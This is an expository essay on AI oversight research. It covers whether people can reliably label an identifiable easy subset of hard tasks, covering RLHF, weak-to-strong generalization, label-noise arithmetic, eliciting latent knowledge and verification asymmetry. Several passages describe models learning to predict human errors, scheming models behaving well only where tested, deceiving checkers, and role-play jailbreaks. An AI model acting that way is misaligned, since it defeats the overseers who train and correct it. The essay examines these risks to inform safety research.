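# Whether humans keep reliable judgment on an identifiable easy subset of hard tasks

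## Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge

Developers use human judgment to train a model that merely continues text to answer questions and follow instructions. People mark the model's answers right or wrong, or say which of two they prefer, and training pushes the model toward the answers they favoured. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. They become less able to do so when the model outperforms them, and on some tasks their judgments may be hardly better than chance. One proposal for such tasks is to have people label only an *easy subset*, the cases they can still judge reliably, and rely on the model to generalize from those to the rest. This requires that such a subset exists and that people can recognize it without already having the answers.

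### How human judgments train a model

In the simplest form of human supervision, a person labels a case, for example by recording whether a program does what the user asked. Language models learn largely from comparisons instead. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that scores any response, to predict which response people preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its responses score highly. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. This probability is 1/2 when the scores are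 equal and approaches 1 as a rises further above b.

After this training, the reward model scores responses in place of people, including far more responses than they could read. It also reproduces their mistakes. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They could still label the responses, and training could continue with those labels. But the labels would carry less information about the truth, and the model might learn to predict what a person would say about the code, since that prediction gets more reward than the correct answer wherever the person is wrong.

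### Stronger judges or better students

Two broad lines of work address this problem. Ansh writes on the Alignment Forum that scalable oversight strengthens the human supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization accepts a weak supervisor and tries to get the model to learn the right thing anyway.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Most of the proposed techniques use AI to help the judge. In debate, models argue for and against an answer and a person decides between them. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in a response before a person rates it. In recursive reward modelling, people supervise a model with the help of assistants they trained in the same way.

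Bowman and colleagues tested such techniques using "sandwiching", an experimental design proposed by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those results against expert judgment or an answer key. In the first experiment, participants answered 100 exam questions, or 100 questions about a long story that they had no time to read, while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each. Unaided, participants answered 57% of the exam questions correctly, well above the 25% expected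 from guessing among four options.

Later evidence is still limited. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Weak-to-strong generalization starts from the observation that a capable model has already learned a great deal before any human labels arrive. The labels may only need to point to a skill that the model has, in which case the model could end up more accurate than the labels themselves. Burns and colleagues studied this with a small model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

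PGR = (student's performance − weak supervisor's performance) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's performance)

The strong ceiling is the performance of the same large model after training on correct labels. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from the weakest supervisors, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across 22 language benchmarks was about 0.25. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 0.8 by adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot response people prefer, ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

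Some recent scores are much higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset, and that nine AI research agents then reached 0.97 in five days. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the agents' better methods produced a gain of half a point on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score computed from the correct answers. On a task that people cannot judge, nobody has those answers, so nobody can compute a PGR or use it to tune a method.

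### What a near-chance label is worth

*Near-chance supervision* is training on labels that are right only slightly more often than guesses, say 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where guesses are right half the time. Different patterns of accuracy can produce that average. Suppose that overseers, the people whose judgments train the model, are right 95% of the time on a tenth of the cases and 50.6% of the time on the rest. Their average is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50.6%, or about 55%. Overseers who are right 55% of the time on every case have the same average, so a test that reports only overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two groups.

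For training, the difference is large. Let p be the probability that a label is right, and assume for now that errors are random and symmetric, meaning that each label goes wrong independently and "yes" turns into "no" as often as the reverse. Count a "yes" as +1 and a "no" as −1. If the true answer is yes, the average label is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Over n labels the signal adds up to n(2p − 1), while the random scatter grows only as √n, so the ratio of signal to noise grows as √n × (2p − 1). The number of labels needed to reach a given ratio is therefore proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², so the information in one label grows roughly as (2p − 1)².

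For a label that is 95% reliable this quantity is 0.9² = 0.81. For one that is 55% reliable it is 0.1² = 0.01. One of the former is worth about 81 of the latter. (The square is an approximation. In Shannon's measure of information the two labels carry 0.714 and 0.0072 bits, a ratio nearer 99.)

The same square appears in learning theory. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, restate a bound by Angluin and Laird. If labels are wrong at random at a rate η, the number of labels sufficient to learn a rule to a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find a similar relationship for a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, corrected for a known rate ε of randomly flipped preferences. The flips multiply their bound on the model's shortfall by 1/(1 − 2ε). A flip rate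 of 45% therefore makes the bound ten times larger, and because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, offsetting this takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

The sums below are for the mixed group of overseers. They assume 1,000 labels spread evenly over the cases and count a perfect label as 1.

| Labels | Number | Reliability | Worth of each | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
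| Easy tenth | 100 | 95% | 0.81 | 81 |
| Remaining cases | 900 | 50.6% | 0.00014 | 0.13 |
| All cases, weighted equally | 1,000 | 55% on average | 0.01 | 10 |

Nearly all the information comes from the 100 labels on easy cases. A developer who can identify those cases has the equivalent of 81 perfect labels and doesn't need overseers to judge the other 900, while one who cannot, and so gives every label the same weight, has the equivalent of about ten. These figures assume that every label is equally relevant to what the model has to learn, but labels on easy cases help with hard ones only if the training carries over.

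A similar result holds where reliability varies between people. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) measure a crowd's quality by the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is a worker's chance of answering correctly. They prove that the number of answers needed per question is inversely proportional to this quality. If one worker in ten is always right and the others guess, the crowd averages 55% and its quality is 0.1. If every worker is right 55% of the time, the average is the same but the quality is 0.01. But their model makes all questions equally hard, so it can't show whether cases differ in the way the proposal needs.

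It would also be hard to show that the 900 remaining labels are better than guessing. Confirming an edge of 0.6 percentage points, to a margin of two standard errors, would take about 28,000 cases with known answers. Without that many, a developer could not tell whether the labels were slightly more accurate than guessing or slightly less.

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student model can approach perfect accuracy even when its supervisor's labels become almost indistinguishable from guesses. In their setting, the student generalizes if it has enough of these weak labels and stays at chance if it has too few. It can succeed because its features emphasize the true pattern more than the supervisor's do. The proof covers linear classifiers on idealized Gaussian data, so it shows that such learning is possible but gives no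 estimate for human labels on real tasks.

### Random and systematic error

The arithmetic above depends on errors being random. A *random error* falls on a case by chance, so another person might well get the same case right, and such errors cancel out as labels accumulate. A *systematic error* recurs on the same kind of case, so further labels repeat it. For example, overseers who approve any program that passes a quick demonstration will repeatedly and wrongly approve programs that fail only under rare conditions.

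Suppose that overseers are right 95% of the time on five cases in nine and 5% of the time on the other four. Their average is again 55%. If they were right 55% of the time on every case, with independent errors, a majority vote of about 270 of them would be right 95% of the time, and a larger crowd would do better. With the systematic pattern, even an enormous crowd gets only five cases in nine right, about 56%. The formula (2p − 1)² does not reveal this failure, because squaring discards the sign, so a label that is right 5% of the time counts as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Karger and colleagues point out that a crowd whose members are always wrong would get a perfect quality score, so they have to assume that workers are right more than half the time on average.

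Burns and colleagues tested the effect on training by holding the accuracy of the labels fixed and changing only the kind of error. In one experiment on science questions, they flipped correct labels at random, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They then used equally accurate labels from a supervisor whose errors the student could easily reproduce, and the student hardly improved on them. In a more extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, which made it trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Future models may be very good at predicting human judgments, which would make human errors easier for them to copy.

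Grading errors can make reinforcement learning lower a model's accuracy instead of raising it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe a grader by a number J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. If the grader's error rate is the same on correct and incorrect answers, J equals 2p − 1. Their model predicts that training raises accuracy when J is above zero, with noise affecting only the speed, leaves it unchanged when J is zero, and lowers it when J is below zero. They trained a small language model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted. J is 0.012 for the 900 labels in the example, so a slight but consistent bias toward wrong answers would make it negative.

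The damage from a systematic error also depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the better case, the student cannot represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, so training filters it out. They also prove that developers cannot in general tell which situation they are in from unlabelled data alone, however plentiful, and need some correct labels. Reliable oversight despite systematic human error is still an open problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the frontiers of research.

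An easy subset might supply correct labels of that kind. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples about which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor's labels were near chance, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. The supervisor was a small model whose confidence matched its accuracy well, which may not be true of people. Ansh suggests in a footnote, crediting Roger Grosse, that training might still work well if people labelled only a small part of the data, such as the cases about which they are very confident. In the worked example, that part was a tenth of the cases, and almost everything that could be learned from the overseers came from it. It is unclear whether real tasks contain such a subset and whether anyone could identify it.

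## The argument for relying on easy cases

Having people label only the cases they can judge would give useful supervision if five premises hold:

1. Hard tasks contain some cases that people judge reliably.
2. People can tell which cases these are.
3. People abstain on the others, by skipping them or marking them unsure.
4. The labelled cases do not mislead the model about the rest.
5. A model trained on the labelled cases does well on the hard ones.

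The conclusion is that oversight of a task need not be near chance even when people's average accuracy on it is near chance. Each proponent defends only part of the argument. Most study how models generalize, so they argue mainly for premise 5 and assume some of the others.

### The case its proponents make

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, described the problem in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He reduced it to yes-or-no judgments for which nobody has the correct answers, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed someone. Besides scalable oversight, he discussed relying on the model to generalize from tasks that people can supervise well. In the most extreme version, developers would collect ordinary human preferences and hope that the model learns human values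 from them. Leike had been sceptical of this but thought it worth testing.

Leike argued that developers can train a model to make judgments that nobody can check, though he acknowledged that this seems impossible. His reason was that developers can supervise many other tasks and can get AI systems to help. The reliable cases might therefore come from outside the hard task.

A year earlier, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan, Leike had described how this might work. People would supervise a reward model on easy tasks that they were confident they could evaluate. If the reward model generalized well, developers could use its scores to train an assistant on harder tasks without human labels. His demanding standard for success was that the model should be about as accurate as one trained on correct answers to the hard problems.

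Ansh describes a protocol closer to the full argument. A person compares two responses from a model, can ask the model to criticize both, and records which is better and how confident they are. Developers train the reward model only on the confident comparisons.

Another reason to train on easy cases is that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. On some specialized physics problems, even people who have or are pursuing a PhD get up to 40% wrong. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model could excel at harder tasks if people supervised only the easier ones.

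Both teams report that training on easy questions helped substantially on hard ones. But their datasets came with correct answers and measures of difficulty, such as school grade or a level from 1 to 5, so nobody had to recognize an easy case or hold back on a hard one. Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume human supervision is generally good on easy tasks. The Allen Institute for AI's *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary of the work by Hase and colleagues, suggests that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. That follows only if overseers can sort easy cases from hard ones themselves.

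### A judge who knows their limits

The argument is attractive because overseers only have to recognize when a case is too hard and be right about the cases they choose to label. Debate and similar techniques, by contrast, have to make people more accurate on the hard cases.

Abstaining also looks cautious. Irving and Askell similarly argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that an AI system facing uncertainty or disagreement can usually delay, gather more data or return the question to people, so inaction is normally a safe fallback. The comparison with overseers is imperfect because the trained model will still have to respond to cases like the ones an overseer skips, and its response will depend on how it generalizes.

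Overseers don't have to abstain perfectly. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, overseers are right 95% of the time on 100 easy ones and 50.6% of the time on the other 900. The table shows what happens if they also label some of the hard cases, assuming that errors are random and every label gets the same weight. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a label, and selective accuracy is accuracy on those cases.

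| Hard cases labelled | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% | 81 |
| 100 | 20% | 73% | 42 |
| 300 | 40% | 62% | 22 |
| 900 | 100% | 55% | 10 |

Overseers who label one hard case for every easy one still keep about half of the value.

### Making more cases easy to judge

The easy subset isn't necessarily fixed. In his talk, Leike described several ways to add to it, with mixed results.

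One way to get cases with known answers is tampering, in which someone takes a response of unknown quality and deliberately adds a flaw. The altered version is most likely worse than the original, so developers know which is better even if nobody could have judged either one alone. Leike warned that the choice of flaws matters a great deal and that it is difficult to make them natural. A model trained on these cases may learn to spot planted flaws but miss those that occur naturally.

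Leike's former team at OpenAI used tampering to train a critic, a model that points out bugs in code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and documented them, and the team rewarded the critic for helpful criticism. The critic missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT, although the test used the same kind of planted bugs as the training. The team then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Leike called the verdict a "resounding 'maybe'".

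The team had clearer results when it trained a model to write answers that are easier to check. One model learned to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a small verifier model would accept, another learned to write convincing wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging whether it was right. When the team rewarded a model for correctness alone, people became less accurate. However, the model that wrote the checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than Leike thought it could have. Still, the experiment suggests that the number of cases people can judge depends partly on how the model presents its work.

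### How the premises depend on one another

Once there are labelled cases to train on, premise 5 is strictly enough for the conclusion. The first three premises explain how people could produce correct labels, and premise 4 gives a reason to expect that training on those labels will work. If the sample were misleading, developers would have no good reason to expect the model to do well on hard cases, though it might do so anyway, for instance because it had already learned the answers and other features of its training led it to report them.

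Recognizing the easy cases matters less if errors are rare and random. If overseers were right 90% of the time on every case, with independent errors, 1,000 of their labels would be as useful as 640 perfect ones, and abstaining would mostly throw information away. The proposal would have little to offer because their average accuracy would not be near chance. If errors are common but still random, collecting more labels can make up for not selecting easy cases, but it takes about 81 unselected labels to replace each easy-case label.

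Overseers also don't need to abstain if they report their confidence, since developers can then give less weight to their less confident answers. Developers could also give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes research on this in an agenda titled *Cognitive Science*. Weighting answers this way removes the need for premise 3 but not for premise 2, because it works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right.

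Ansh doubts that fields people can evaluate are systematically easier than fields they can't. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, and people may be better at evaluating it only because far more work has gone into it. Ansh would therefore train models on difficult work in fields with reliable evaluation and hope that they generalize to AI safety research. Overseers would no longer need to pick out easy cases one by one, but the approach would depend entirely on transfer between fields. Ansh concedes that transfer from cryptography to a field as distant as population ethics would probably be harder than transfer from easy cases to hard ones, and that models will eventually need to generalize to harder work too.

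These ways of relaxing the argument fail if people are confidently wrong. Suppose the 100 extra cases in the table's second row are misleading items, on which most people confidently make the same mistake, and overseers are right about only 5% of them. Selective accuracy falls to 50%. If the easy and misleading cases bear on the same rule, their labels cancel out, and the model learns nothing about that rule from the 200 labels. Confident error breaks premises 2, 3 and 4 at once, because overseers mistake the misleading cases for easy ones and label them, and those labels train the model in the wrong direction. Collecting more labels or discounting doubtful ones would not help.

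The failure that is hardest to detect involves premises 4 and 5. Burns and colleagues describe training on easy cases alone as a covariate shift: the cases in training differ from those in later use, but the correct answer to any given case stays the same. This is harmless if the model learns the right rule, but a wrong rule can give the same answers on every easy case and different answers on hard ones. Neither training on easy cases nor testing on easy cases that the developers held back can distinguish the two rules.

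For example, a model that learned to predict overseers' judgments would be no more accurate than the overseers, who are right 55% of the time in the worked example. But its developers could measure its accuracy only on the easy cases, where it would be 95%.

Leike's original plan, as he described it to Filan, avoided this problem by having people check a small random sample of everything the system did, so the checked cases would resemble the unchecked ones. But a random sample of a hard task consists mostly of cases that people can't judge. Choosing the easy cases gives better labels but a less representative sample.

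*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post accompanying a 2026 paper of the same title, notes that developers cannot directly evaluate a model's performance on tasks that are hard to supervise, so they have to predict how it will generalize. In a 2023 essay, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike called this a "leap of faith on generalization" and said he was not a fan of it. He expected very capable models to understand when developers were relying on generalization in this way, which would make that a natural moment for a model to turn against them.

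Some partial checks are available. Ansh suggests testing the same methods, and even the same models, in similar fields where the answers are known, but warns that a scheming model could recognize those fields and behave well only there. Leike suggested to Filan that developers train one model by generalization and another with scalable oversight, then compare their answers. If the answers disagreed, at least one model would be wrong, but agreement would be weaker evidence because both models might have learned the same human mistakes.

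### Three ways to reject the argument

Some hard tasks may have no easy subset. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) offers natural support for this view. It argues that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Leike, who is more optimistic overall, also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. But people can have flawed judgment on a task without misjudging every case in it, so someone who denies premise 1 has to argue that they misjudge every case. If they do, overseers who know their limits will abstain on every case, and developers will have to make cases checkable or take them from other tasks.

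A different objection is that the easy subset exists but nobody can identify it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, assumes that people are wrong on only a small share of questions but that nobody knows which ones. Most cases would then be easy, but asking overseers to label only what they feel sure of would not remove the errors if they felt just as sure of their wrong answers. Developers would need another sign that a label is correct, or a procedure that tolerates a few errors regardless of which questions they affect. The post tries to design such a procedure.

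Finally, people may find the easy subset and label it correctly, but the subset may be unrepresentative. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine regardless of what happened. Developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the system's knowledge. In the standard example, the cameras film a diamond, and people label whether it is still there in simple situations that they fully understand.

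Two different reporters would fit those labels. The *direct translator* reports what the system knows about the diamond, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person looking at the video would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in two cases. If the diamond is on its pedestal and the video shows it there, both reporters say it is there. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the human simulator still says it is there, while the direct translator says it is gone.

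In this example, supervision can fail even though the first three premises hold. More labels of the same kind would not help, because both reporters predict them equally well. Developers would need correct labels for cases where the reporters disagree, which are the cases where the video fools people. Leike wrote in a 2023 essay that extremely expensive checks might settle a few such cases.

The example shows that a model could learn the wrong rule from correct labels, but it doesn't estimate how often real models would. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that a concept such as honesty will come naturally enough to a future model for developers to elicit it. Leike gave Filan examples of training that carried over to new situations and training that didn't. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions from almost entirely English examples, but it also followed them in other languages.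 ChatGPT learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, yet often complied when users framed the same requests as role play. Leike said he did not know why the two cases differed and did not think anyone else did.

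## What makes a case easy or checkable

The argument's premise is that hard tasks contain some easy cases, but a case can be easy in one sense and not in another.

| Sense of "easy" | Measure | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to answer | Time taken | Many people quickly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, which is Canberra |
| Usually answered correctly | Share of people who are right | Most adults can count the words on a page, but it takes them a while |
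| Agreed on | Share of people who give the same answer | People with the same misconception agree on a wrong answer |
| Low in school grade | Year in which schools teach it | Children learn addition early, but adding two very long numbers is slow and invites slips |
| Easy for a model | Share of models that are right | Most models can answer some medical exam questions that medical students often get wrong |
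| Easy to check | Cost of testing an answer | The code of a combination lock is hard to find but takes seconds to try |

The proposal needs cases that overseers usually judge correctly. Overseers mostly evaluate responses instead of writing them, so the relevant measure of easiness is how often their verdict on a response is correct. The other kinds of easiness are useful only if they predict how often those verdicts are correct.

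Agreement among human graders may not predict which questions are easy for a model to grade. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short written answers, found no reliable relationship between how well human graders agreed with each other and how well the models agreed with the humans. Some questions that people graded consistently were hard for the models, and some that people disagreed on were not.

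### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

Exam designers usually estimate difficulty from people's answers, using *item response theory*. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with a person and a question in place of the two responses. The person has a 50% chance of answering correctly when their ability equals the question's difficulty. The table applies the formula to two overseers and three cases.

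| Difficulty of the case | Overseer with ability 1 | Overseer with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 99% |
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |

If "easy" means that the overseer is right at least 95% of the time, the case must be at least about 2.9 units below the overseer's ability. By that definition, one of the three cases is easy for the weaker overseer and two are easy for the stronger one.

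The formula allows accuracy to fall toward zero, although someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time. A common extension adds a floor at the guessing rate, which would raise the 27% in the table to 63%. But with that floor, the model can't describe misleading items, on which people do worse than guessing.

The Rasch model also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, although abler people get more of them right. This may hold roughly within a group of similar people but fail between groups such as accountants and nurses, who will not find the same questions hard. Difficulty figures therefore describe the questions only in relation to the people who took the test.

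The order of difficulty differs considerably between people and AI models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on about 4,200 exam questions to estimate each question's difficulty, then compared the estimates with difficulty figures from real students. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on school mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. The reverse was rare, with most models failing on no more than 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest.

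Some of this mismatch arises because the exams were too easy for the models. More than nine in ten models solved three-quarters of the medical questions, which left few differences to rank. But *RIDE* (2025) reports a similarly weak correlation, 0.34, between human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems and the difficulty of the same problems for 35 models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that school grade and expert ratings do little better. Developers who select cases that are easy for models will therefore not necessarily get cases that overseers judge well.

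### Hard to find, easy to check

A case is *checkable* if people can test its answer with reasonable effort, however hard the answer was to find. Proofs found by AI are a clear example, because a computer can check them even if hardly anyone could have produced or followed them.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many operations it takes to multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ operations for n-by-n matrices. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. The new proof shows that the lowest possible value is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the result comes as a 111-page paper and as a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program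 called a kernel checks every step of a proof.

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof of more than 250,000 lines and having two separate checkers accept it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had expected any proof that the exponent ω exceeds 2 to be extremely hard. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he now presumes that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless there is information to the contrary, though experts may need years to understand them.

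People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, because Lean can confirm only that the statement has a proof, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing only the definitions and the theorem, and Comparator tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. Comparator would not detect a mistake in the trusted file.

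For the matrix result, the trusted file is short and readable. It lists the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, and states that the exponent is 9/4. However, Maier notes that the file leaves out division, which the paper's main theorem allows. This makes little difference, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms can generally avoid division without raising the exponent. But a reader has to know this to see how closely the formal theorem matches the paper's.

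Small changes can matter much more. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on certain sets reaches a maximum, meaning that there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" gives a different claim, that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of either claim, and current systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean accept both versions.

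Such mismatches also happen in research. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent on formal versions of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The agent solved nine, and after each solution experts compared the formal statement with the original conjecture. For two problems, the agent's first proofs used a different notion of "density" from the intended one. On a problem from another list, it solved a version about real numbers before Ben Green, who had posed the problem, clarified that he meant complex numbers. The agent later settled the corrected versions too.

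The team also made part of this judgment checkable. When a model had translated conjectures about number sequences into Lean, the agent had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture. People still reviewed the statements by hand afterwards.

Checking a short statement is a far smaller job than checking 111 pages, but it still takes human judgment, and formal proof leaves other judgments to humans too. On the Lean community's chat forum (2026), Joseph Myers discussed a batch of AI solutions to Erdős problems, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Myers wrote that formal proof could help separate the flawed solutions from the correct ones but would do little to show whether the results were interesting. A piece of work can therefore be checkable for correctness but not for value,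 and judging value is closer to a fuzzy task.

### The dispute over checking and solving

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the difference between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking the answer the "asymmetry of verification". He gives the example of sudoku, which is slow to solve and quick to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

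Preparation can make a task easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a programmer with a thorough set of tests can assess code without reading it. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. But developers hardly need human labels when a computer can do the checking, so the easy subset matters most for tasks that a person still has to check.

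John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that checking a solution is not easier in general than finding one. Wentworth thinks the opposite belief often comes from NP, which is roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think some NP problems are hard to solve, but NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

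Paul Christiano replied that people rely on more ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort behind it. A checker also doesn't have to settle every case. Someone who receives a program too tangled to follow can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. An overseer who abstains on unclear cases does something similar but gets no clearer version in return.

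Wentworth answered that sending work back does not help against someone who is trying to fool the checker, because the work that gets through may only look clear. It is easier, for example, to write secure software than to establish that someone else's software is secure. Christiano agreed that this is hard for arbitrary software, because an attacker needs to hide only one flaw while a defender has to look everywhere. But he argued that people can easily confirm a flaw once an AI has pointed it out. Leike makes the same point about bugs in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. An overseer who approves a program, however, needs to establish that no flaws remain, which is much harder than confirming a reported flaw.

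The two also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Wentworth thought people would rarely notice when they had failed to check something properly, so a shortage of known failures proves little. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth comes out, such as contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He had found that laypeople could recognize those tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. That supports his claim about confirming flaws but doesn't show how often people would have found the tricks unaided.

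In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of his wider disagreement with Christiano about AI to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a lot of work to AI.

Relying on an easy subset requires only that people can check some cases, so Wentworth's counterexample does not rule it out. Deception is a more serious problem for the proposal, since a model that learns to fool its checkers could fill the apparent easy subset with hard cases.

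Whether a case is easy to check also depends on what people are checking for. One of Wei's examples is that a layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, though a team of engineers took years to build it. A layperson can see that the pages load and the photos appear, but not whether the site leaks passwords, so checking that a site works and checking that it is secure are separate cases, even for the same code.

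### One person, a group and a person with tools

A case can be easy for one member of a group but not for the group as a whole. Suppose nine people vote on a yes-or-no question. One is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, and the other eight guess. The majority will be right only about 62% of the time. The group can match the specialist's accuracy only if it can identify the specialist and follow their answer.

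Tools can make some cases checkable that neither one person nor a group could judge unaided. With a proof checker, the overseer has to judge whether a short statement says what was meant, rather than whether a long proof is valid. With a set of tests, the overseer reads results instead of code. The overseer's accuracy then depends on the tool and on how well the new question matches the original. If the tests omit a rare condition, a program that fails only under that condition will pass, however carefully the overseer reads the results.

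Anyone estimating how many cases are easy has to specify who judges them and with what help, because a figure measured on specialists using proof checkers would not apply to crowdworkers without them.

### Marks that people can read without the answers

The easy subset is identifiable only if people can tell which cases are easy without knowing the right answers. Difficulty estimates from item response theory do not meet this condition, because calculating them requires the right answers. Developers can test a method for identifying easy cases on a sample with known answers, but the method must then work on cases whose answers they do not know.

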